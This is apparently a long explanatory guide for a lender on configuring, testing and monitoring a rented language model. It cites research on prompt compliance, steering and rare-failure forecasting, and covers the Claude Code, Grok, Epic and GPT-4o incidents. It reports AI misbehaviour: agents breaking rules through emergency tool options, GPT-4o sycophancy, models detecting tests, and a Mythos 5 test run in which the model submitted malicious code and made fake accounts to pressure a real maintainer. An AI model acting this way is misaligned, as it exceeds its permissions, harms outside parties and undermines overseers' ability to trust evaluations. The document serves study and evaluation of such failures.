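A transformer needs about 2P + 4LdN arithmetic operations to process one token, where P is the number of weights, L the number of layers, d their width and N the number of tokens in the context. For a model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers of width 4,096, the first term is 14 billion. The second term is for attention, the step that compares each token with the others, and it exceeds the first when the context is longer than about 26,700 tokens. Shikder, Dey and colleagues (2026) note in *An explicit operator explains end-to-end computation in the modern neural networks* that the computation attention needs for a whole document grows with the square of the document's length, so a document twice as long needs four times as many comparisons.

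At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 14 GB of memory. It also stores about half a megabyte of data for every token in a conversation, unless its design compresses this data. Ten simultaneous conversations of 4,000 tokens each would need another 21 GB.

Operators can use the number of layers to guess where a model might fail. Layers run one after another, so this model has only 32 rounds of calculation before it produces each token. It may get a long repayment schedule wrong unless it writes out the intermediate results or uses a calculator.

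Many large models also use expert routing, in which a small router sends each token through only a few of the model's blocks of weights, called experts. A model with 100 billion weights that uses 10 billion for each token needs about as much computation as a 10-billion-weight model, but it needs 200 GB of memory to hold all its weights. If two experts have nearly equal router scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, and this can change the reply. The architecture does not assign subjects to experts, so the lender cannot assume that one of them handles finance.

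An operator can use these facts to plan its budget and decide what to test, but can learn little from them about how the model will treat customers. Even an exact equation for the architecture would not change that. Shikder and colleagues derived one for S4D, a type of network that does not use attention and whose computing needs grow only in proportion to the length of the text. The equation describes the whole path from input to output, but it contains tables of weights set by training, so two S4D models with the same equation can give opposite answers.

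### Sparse language models

Some researchers have tried to make language models easier to understand by training them differently. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections.

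They gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could still do the task when every other unit was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention step copies that information to the end of the text. Disabling the circuits while leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance, confirming that the model relied on them.

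Another circuit computes a list's nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to leave out a closing bracket. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is mechanistic understanding in the full sense, because the researchers used their knowledge of the parts to predict behaviour on new inputs.

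Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Models of this size are still far too weak to answer the lender's customers. The team fully worked through only three circuits, each of which took about a day's work. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of a sparse model's nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, unlike those of ordinary models.

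### Concept bottlenecks and Steerling-8B

A concept-bottleneck model scores a set of named concepts and then calculates its answer from those scores. The lender could build one that scores each message for "complaint", "hardship" and "fraud", and uses only those three scores to choose a department. Staff could read the scores and correct any that were wrong.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model of this kind with 8 billion weights. Just before choosing a token, the model divides its internal state into three parts. The first, k, combines 33,732 named concepts. The second, u, combines about 100,000 concepts that the model found during training and nobody has named. The third, ε, is whatever remains. The score of a possible token y is then

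score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y is the list of weights for that token. The sum is exact, so a reader can see how much each concept added. When a user asked about putting all their savings into one stock, "Risk and Danger" contributed most to one part of the answer.

Only this last step becomes readable. Most of the model is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and how it determines each concept's activity remains opaque. Guide Labs reports that concepts account for more than 84% of the contribution to each token, but this includes unnamed concepts. *Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the release, objects that training a model to match labels could make it look readable even if the labelled concepts do not drive its decisions. The exact sum partly answers this objection, because each concept's score does affect the choice of token, but a score labelled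 "risk" could still carry other information.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six other open models of similar size scored between 48.2 and 67.3. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much training computation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of readability on performance. Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, and reports a small loss in performance that stayed constant as the models grew.

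*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could use the concepts to correct the model's mistakes. A physician wrote 132 descriptions of medical hazards, of which Steerling-8B recognised 47 and missed 85. The researchers then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. In the main result, this corrected 17 misses but made the model miss 25 hazards it had previously recognised. Changing random concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 hazards, and the difference between changing hazard concepts and random ones was small enough to be due to chance. The 17 corrections came from switching the hazard concepts off, although one would expect switching them on to help.

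This is only one task, and only 8% of the named concepts are medical, although Basu and colleagues describe them all that way. They also replaced the concept scores directly, whereas Guide Labs describes a method that adds a concept's direction to the model's internal state at several layers. If the lender used such a model, it could see which concepts contributed to a misleading reply about late fees, but it would still have to test whether changing them made later replies more accurate.

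## Setting the configuration and testing changes to it

The lender can decide which tools its rented language model may use, what instructions the model receives before each message and which of its replies reach a customer, but cannot alter the model's architecture. Ordinary software enforces some of these settings exactly. Others only make a behaviour more likely, and the lender has to measure by how much.

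### Firm and loose settings

| Setting | What it acts on | Effect | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and tools | Actions that the surrounding software will carry out | Guaranteed, if the software works correctly | Operator |
| Output filter | The finished reply | Guaranteed for exact rules; probable if a model does the filtering | Operator; supplier for its own filters |
| Sampling options | The choice of each token | Exact for the probabilities; uncertain for the quality of the reply | Operator, where the supplier allows it |
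| Reasoning effort | How much the model writes before it answers | Probable | Operator, within the supplier's range |
| System prompt | The text the model reads first | Probable | Operator; the supplier may add its own |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | Probable | Whoever holds the weights; customers, if the supplier sells the service |
| Steering vectors | The activations | Probable, often with side effects | Whoever runs the model |

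Fine-tuning retrains the model a little, so it is not strictly a setting, but operators use it for the same purposes.

Suppose the lender wants only its staff to grant payment holidays. If it gives the assistant no tool for granting them, neither a customer's message nor a mistake by the model can put one on an account. The lender can protect account details in a similar way by having its software take the account number from the customer's login, so the model never chooses whose balance to fetch. A programmer can check both arrangements without understanding the model's internals. However, they limit only what the assistant does, so it could still falsely tell a customer that it had granted a payment holiday.

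An output filter can catch some false statements. A rule that blocks any percentage missing from today's rate table will stop every wrong rate written in digits, but it will miss one written in words, such as "nine and a half per cent". A second model could recognise rates in words, but it would sometimes block good replies and pass bad ones. The supplier may also run its own filters.

### Temperature and reasoning effort

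At temperature T, a token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z / T). Suppose the assistant has written "You" and must choose the next word in a sentence about qualifying for a payment holiday. To keep the example small, assume only three words are possible:

| Word | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| may | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| could | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
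| will | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the unjustified promise "will" much rarer. Another option, top-p, can exclude it. With top-p at 0.9, the software keeps the most probable words until their combined probability is at least 90% and discards the rest. At a temperature of 1, "may" and "could" together reach 91%, so the software discards "will".

Both options work with whatever scores the model produces. If "will" had the highest score, a lower temperature would make the false promise more common. Steady output is also weak evidence that a prompt is well written. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked 20 genes from the same experimental data. Some produced nearly the same list on every run of one prompt, but a very different list when the wording changed slightly.

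Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it replies. Paying ChatGPT users can set it with a slider, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). More reasoning generally improves answers but makes them slower and more expensive. The lender cannot calculate how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a lower level, so it has to test both levels.

### How reliably models follow a system prompt

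Models sometimes break even a single instruction that nothing contradicts. *Control Illusion* (2025) found that six models followed individual constraints 74.8–90.8% of the time. When a user's instruction contradicted the system prompt, the models did not reliably give the system prompt priority. In *SEQUOR* (2026), models followed even one constraint less accurately as a conversation went on, and accuracy fell much more steeply when users added several constraints along the way.

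Whether a model follows a rule in its prompt also depends on the kind of rule. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, compared a GPT-4o career adviser's system prompts with the 17,930 turns of its conversations in two studies. In the larger study, 72% of replies kept to a limit of two sentences, and 98% of sessions ended with the scripted closing. The prompt also told the adviser not to validate everything users said and to ask gently challenging questions. The adviser praised or reassured users in 51.7% of turns and challenged them in 1.2%. The two human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge, so the 1.2% figure is less certain. Still, more than half the participants completed all four sessions without being challenged.

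An operator can count sentences automatically but has to read the conversations to notice a missing challenge. The lender should therefore replace "be open about fees" with a more specific rule, such as "state the late fee in dollars whenever a customer asks about paying late", so that it can search its logs for replies that break the rule.

Extra information can weaken a rule that is otherwise clear. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, set up 12 models as purchasing assistants that had to choose a supplier of printer toner. Suppliers with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 or more, and the others charged as little as $2,800. The system prompt told the assistant to watch costs and described a state regulation on certification. This table gives the percentage of trials in which four of the models chose a certified supplier:

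| Model | "Requires" certified suppliers | The same, plus an unlikely $2,400 fine | Regulation "covering" such purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 |

The second wording states the same obligation as the first, yet Gemini 3 Flash always complied under the first and usually did not under the second. The third wording never states what the regulation requires, so low compliance there is partly due to the prompt. Compliance across all conditions ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, but those conditions included a wording that made the rule optional, so the range overstates how often models disobey a clear instruction.

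Operators often put rules in documents that the model looks up. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on 12 open-weight models doing office work in simulated organisations. Each task could be completed only by breaking a rule, such as by paying an invoice that lacked a second signature. The models broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user's instruction stated it, and in 32.2% when it was in an internal document. Telling the models to keep going until the task was done, and sending them back to work whenever they stopped, raised these rates to 8.5% and 43.6%.

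The averages combine two distinct groups of models. Without the pressure to finish, six models broke 50–66% of the document rules and the other six broke 0.5–6.2%. Models rarely broke a rule because they didn't know it. In 87 of 98 sampled violations under pressure, the model had written the rule down before breaking it. Models most often broke rules by using an emergency option in one of the work tools after the normal route was blocked. An operator can prevent this kind of violation by removing the option from the tool.

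### How much wording alone changes results

Trivial changes to a prompt can affect a model's answers. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of up to 76 percentage points in accuracy between prompt formats that differed only in details such as spacing and capital letters. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing the character that separates the examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points.

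In *The Wording Effect* (2026), Thakur, An and colleagues reworded test questions in about 20 ways each without changing the correct answer. They ran eight open-weight models at temperature zero to limit random variation. On school mathematics problems, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wording, but it answered 38.2% of the problems correctly in every wording and 99.2% correctly in at least one.

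The worst-case score counts a problem as failed if the model gets even one version of it wrong, so a low error rate can produce a large gap. A model that answered each version correctly 95% of the time, independently, would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. Phi-4's score is compatible with an error rate of around 5% on any one version. That rate is more useful to the lender than the worst-case score, because each customer asks in their own words.

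Stronger models are sensitive too, though less so. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models from 2025 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful changes to individual words, such as typos and split words, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at a higher setting. A single type of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases, so the lender should compare suppliers using messages that contain its customers' own spelling mistakes.

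*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that a system prompt telling models to follow instructions better did not make them more reliable. One prompt that assigned a persona made Qwen3-8B much less reliable but had little or no effect on Llama 3.3 70B. The lender should therefore retest its prompt whenever it changes models.

### Which outputs prompting can reach

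Before spending weeks on a prompt, an operator might want to know whether any prompt could produce the desired result. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft, to answer this question. An outcome is reachable from a given start to a conversation if some allowed input can produce it. A set of outcomes is controllable if each is reachable from every start or, in the practical version, from a large share of starts.

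The method needs no access to the model's internals. The operator divides outcomes into N categories, draws prompts at random and records which categories appear. To have confidence 1 − δ of seeing every category whose probability is at least p, it needs m replies, where

m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)).

Suppose the lender sorts replies into ten levels of formality and sets both p and δ at 5%. It then needs 104 replies. If none of them is at the most informal level, the lender can be 95% confident that its prompts produce that level less than 5% of the time.

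That covers only one way of starting a conversation. To estimate which outcomes are reachable from at least 90% of starts, the lender needs 57 randomly chosen starts, according to a second formula, if it allows an error of 5% and a 5% chance of exceeding that error. Mistakes in the 57 separate estimates could add up, so each estimate must be more certain. With 180 replies per start, or 10,260 in all, the overall confidence is about 90%.

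The guarantee depends on the operator's choice of prompts, conversation starts and measure of the outcome. If any of these changes, the operator must repeat the test. An outcome that never appears in the test could still occur with a prompt nobody sampled. The method also does not cover outcomes rarer than p, which could still affect many of the lender's customers.

Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for stories at a requested level of formality, and gave feedback after each attempt. None could reach every level within five turns. Adding five examples to the first prompt allowed Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B to do so, but not SmolLM3-3B. A model that can reach every level may still miss the one requested. Larger Qwen models did better, but on a scale from 0 to 1 even the 14-billion-weight version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

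### Changing the weights or the activations

If prompting is not enough, fine-tuning can make a model follow its instructions more reliably. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions from the system, developer, user and tools. Its average score for respecting the intended order of priority rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, also improved models considerably with realistic training examples, but concluded that current techniques could not ensure that models obey. Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on other tasks. For example, models trained on insecure code became deceptive.

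Steering vectors change the activations while the model runs and leave the weights alone. To make one for concise replies, a researcher records the activations at one layer for prompts that call for brevity and for prompts that call for length. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction, v. During each reply, the software changes the activations h to

h′ = h + α × n × v,

where α is the strength of the push and n adjusts it to suit the layer. The lender cannot do this to its rented model because it has no access to the activations. The supplier can, and steering vectors were among the methods Anthropic listed for Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

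In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to steer 67 behaviours in three open-weight models. Between 15 and 20 of the behaviours in each model did not respond reliably. Steering one of the others changed, on average, about 22 to 33 further behaviours, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Two behaviours can also affect each other in opposite ways. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

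Ong and colleagues used the weights and ordinary output to predict whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour, and were right in 68–78% of cases. Such predictions help an operator decide what to test first, but they are wrong too often to replace testing. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites evidence that a steering vector's intended effect can also vary, appearing on some inputs but failing or reversing on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links reliability to how closely the differences between individual pairs of examples agree in direction. A researcher can check this agreement before using the vector.

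### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes didn't affect the API, so they wouldn't have affected the lender's assistant, but any programmers at the lender who used Claude Code could have noticed the decline.

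On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic knew from its tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter delays. Users could choose a higher level, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the option more prominent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and later called it the wrong trade-off.

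The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save users money when they resumed a session after more than an hour away. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can see why it made each edit. The new code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block of reasoning. Claude kept working but became forgetful and repetitive, and chose tools oddly. The repeated deletions also prevented Claude Code from reusing stored text, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

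The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions when engineers tried to reproduce it. They took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 of them open and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. A test suite based on how real customers work would have included idle sessions.

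On 16 April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length, and added a word limit to Claude Code's system prompt. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of tests had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests and an ablation, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

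The three changes began on different dates and affected different users, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching before editing to editing first. A customer who keeps detailed logs can therefore document a decline, even if only the supplier can find the cause.

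Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and still tests the effect of individual lines. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review, and it limits instructions written for one model to that model. It also gives changes that might make the model less capable a trial period and releases them gradually. More of its staff will use the same version as the public.

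### Grok's altered instructions

Three incidents at xAI in 2025 had more public effects. In February, someone changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, to stop it from naming Elon Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers remained milder after the company removed the instruction, which suggests that xAI may also have been using other controls.

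On 14 May, another unauthorised change made Grok bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. Whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI restored the old prompt, promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

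The third incident began late on 7 July, when an update accidentally brought back old instructions. Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler" before xAI disabled it 16 hours after the update. In an explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said its engineers had run ablations and found three lines that together led Grok to echo extremist posts. The lines instructed it to be unafraid of offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human.

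Outsiders had suspected a different line, an instruction in the published prompt that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI had removed it on 8 July. Willison first guessed that this instruction was the cause, then noted that the lines xAI blamed had never appeared in its published prompts. xAI was updating those by hand, and he urged it to publish each new prompt automatically. He also quotes a reader's objection that small prompt changes do not make other companies' models behave this way. If that is right, the three lines triggered the failure, but Grok's training had made it susceptible to them.

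### How many tasks a comparison needs

A small decline like the one Anthropic found is easy to miss. Suppose the lender's assistant handles 80% of test messages correctly and a new prompt would reduce this to 77%. If the lender tries each version on a separate random set of messages, the number it needs for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23] / (0.80 − 0.77)² ≈ 2,900.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With 200 messages per version, the lender would usually miss it.

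Running both versions on the same messages can take far fewer, because a hard message is then hard for both. Only the messages on which the versions differ matter. If b is the share that only the old version handles correctly and c is the share that only the new one does, then

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c) / (b − c)².

| Only the old version is correct | Only the new version is correct | Messages needed |
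|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | About 610 |
| 10% | 7% | About 1,480 |
| 18.4% | 15.4% | About 2,900 |

The fall is three points in every row. In the last row, the two versions succeed and fail independently, so testing both on the same messages does not reduce the number needed. In the first row, 610 messages would produce about 30 that only the old version handles correctly and 12 that only the new one does. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur in less than 1% of tests. Lee and colleagues used this kind of comparison, called McNemar's test. With 194 tasks, they could clearly detect a large effect, a rise in one model's violations from 64.9% to 89.7%.

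Some of the differences come from random sampling, so the lender should also run the old version twice and count how many messages get different results. If the two runs differ on 15% of messages, a comparison based on one run per version will need many more than 610 messages.

Ablating a 30-line prompt one line at a time on 610 messages takes 18,300 runs, plus 610 with the full prompt. At a 5% false-alarm rate, one or two harmless lines would probably look important, so the lender should retest any suspect line on fresh messages. Removing single lines can also miss effects that depend on several lines together. Anthropic found that its word limit had done harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

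After these tests, the lender could give the new version to a random 5% of customers. That is about 275 messages a day, so collecting 2,900 would take 11 days. The lender should check those replies before releasing the change to everyone.

### What to record for each change

The lender keeps one entry for every change, however small. An entry for a word limit might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
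|---|---|
| What changed | System prompt version 42 adds "Keep replies under 80 words"; same model identifier, temperature and tools |
| Why | Customers complained about long replies |
| Test results | 610 stored messages: only version 41 correct on 14, only version 42 correct on 12; a fall of up to 2 points remains possible |
| Who approved it | The head of customer service, who did not write the change |
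| How to undo it | Restore version 41; the engineer on duty may do this at any hour without asking |

The lender should save the complete prompt as its software sends it, because Grok's old instructions returned through a code update that nobody had treated as a prompt change. It should also check the live prompt after undoing a change. InfoQ reports that one user still found instructions to be brief in Claude Code after Anthropic said it had removed the word limit. Each logged reply should include the version number of the prompt that produced it. If version 42 turns out to omit the late fee, the lender can find the customers who received replies produced with that version and write to them.

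## Measuring behaviour before release and in use

Comparing two prompts shows which works better, but both could still be too unreliable for customers. Before releasing its assistant, the lender wants to know how many bad replies the assistant would send in a year. The lender can estimate this by sending test messages and marking the replies, without seeing the model's weights or activations. The estimate depends on assumptions about the tests, and well-tested systems have failed because one of those assumptions was false.

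### What a clean test shows

Suppose the lender sends 3,000 test messages and every reply is acceptable. If the assistant fails on each message with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n acceptable replies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The lender wants the largest p that would still give a clean test at least 5% of the time, so it solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

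When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%, or 2,000 bad replies in 2 million messages a year. The true number may be zero, but a clean result would be unlikely if it were above 2,000. Lowering the limit to 20 bad replies a year would take 300,000 tests without a failure. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 4.7 divided by the number of tests, or roughly 3,200 bad replies a year.

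The limit is much weaker for any one kind of message. If 150 of the test messages are about a customer who has died, the limit for that subject is 3/150, or 2%. If relatives send 20,000 such messages a year, up to 400 could get a bad reply.

The calculation assumes that the system has not changed since the test, and also that:

- the test messages are a fair sample of what customers will write;
- each test is independent of the others;
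- whoever marks the replies recognises every bad one;
- the model behaves the same way in a test as it does with customers.

The lender can work out how much some of these errors would raise the limit. If its 3,000 messages are really 100 messages in 30 wordings each, and all the wordings of a message pass or fail together, it has run only 100 independent tests. The limit is then 3%, or 60,000 bad replies. If instead the markers notice only half of the bad replies, the limit doubles from 2,000 to 4,000.

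### Forecasting rare failures

Marking one reply per message gives only a pass or a fail, even if the same message would get a bad reply one time in 50. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimate the probability p that each message produces the bad behaviour. They do this by sampling many replies or by reading the model's next-word probabilities. They then convert p into a score:

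ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of messages above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of messages.

Along such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of messages multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the lender tests 1,000 messages and finds that one in 100 has at least a 1% chance of a bad reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a 4.6% chance. The factor is then two-thirds:

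| One message in | −ln p | Chance of a bad reply is at least | How the lender knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.05 | 13% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.36 | 26% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.91 | 40% | Forecast |

Testing one reply to each of the 1,000 messages could easily have revealed no problems. According to the forecast, a few of the lender's customers each year will probably write something that triggers a bad reply nearly half the time.

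Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The share of forecasts within a factor of ten was 86% when they predicted from 900 queries to 90,000. Even within that margin, a forecast of 1% could mean a true value anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

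An operator can also calculate the chance of receiving at least one dangerous message, meaning one whose risk of a bad reply is at or above a chosen level. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives this chance as 1 − sⁿ, where s is the share of messages below that level and n is the number of messages. If one message in a million has more than a 50% chance of a bad reply, the probability that a year's 2 million messages include at least one such message is 86%.

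Both methods assume that future messages come from the same distribution as the test messages. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where the distribution changes, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than their tests. If customers start asking about a new product, the lender needs new test messages to make a new forecast.

### When conditions differ: Epic's sepsis model

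In 2018, the health-records company Epic released a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites. In 2021, a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

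Other hospitals had similar trouble. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs that varied between sites from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

The model was a logistic regression, one of the easiest types to read, so a complex architecture did not cause the problem. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that one cause was the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model may partly have been detecting the doctor's suspicion. Its developers had also compared its predictions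 with nonclinical labels for sepsis.

Epic released a second version in 2022, built from boosted trees, which each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. It beat the first version at every site, but the sites still differed:

| Health system | AUC | Score at which alerts catch 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
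|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The results also depend on what counts as one prediction. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but the AUCs in the table count each visit once. When Wong and colleagues instead tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, Michigan's AUC fell to 0.75. Staff there would have had to check 69 alerts to find one real case.

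The lender faces the same problem if it expands into a new region. It could have staff decide the first 1,000 local applications while the credit model scores them in the background, as the four health systems did with Epic's old model after switching to the new one. Once borrowers have had time to default, the lender can compare the scores with repayments and set a local threshold. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's original model.

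### When the test measures the wrong thing: GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

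OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update before release. The standard test results mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

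The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, since users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI also used such ratings to judge the trial, so the trial shared a bias with the training. OpenAI would probably have drawn the same wrong conclusion from a larger trial, with more confidence.

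The lender would make a similar mistake if it judged its assistant by customer ratings. A customer who reads "Yes, you qualify for a payment holiday" will probably rate the reply highly, whether or not it is true. The lender should also have staff check a sample of replies against its lending rules and the customer's account. If an experienced employee finds a new version too eager to please, the lender should collect examples, define the fault and count how often it occurs in each version.

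### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave better when it detects that someone is testing it. Researchers call this detection "evaluation awareness". Anthropic did not report full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model often wrote that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in a real emergency.

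A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while it had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the task that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

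The institute wanted to know whether the model had made an honest mistake. It published its findings in October 2026, with an introduction in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe how they replayed the incident:

1. They stopped the record just before the model submitted its malicious code, and condensed the earlier work into a summary. Agents often continue long tasks from such summaries.
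2. They edited the summary to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person and the internet connection was real.
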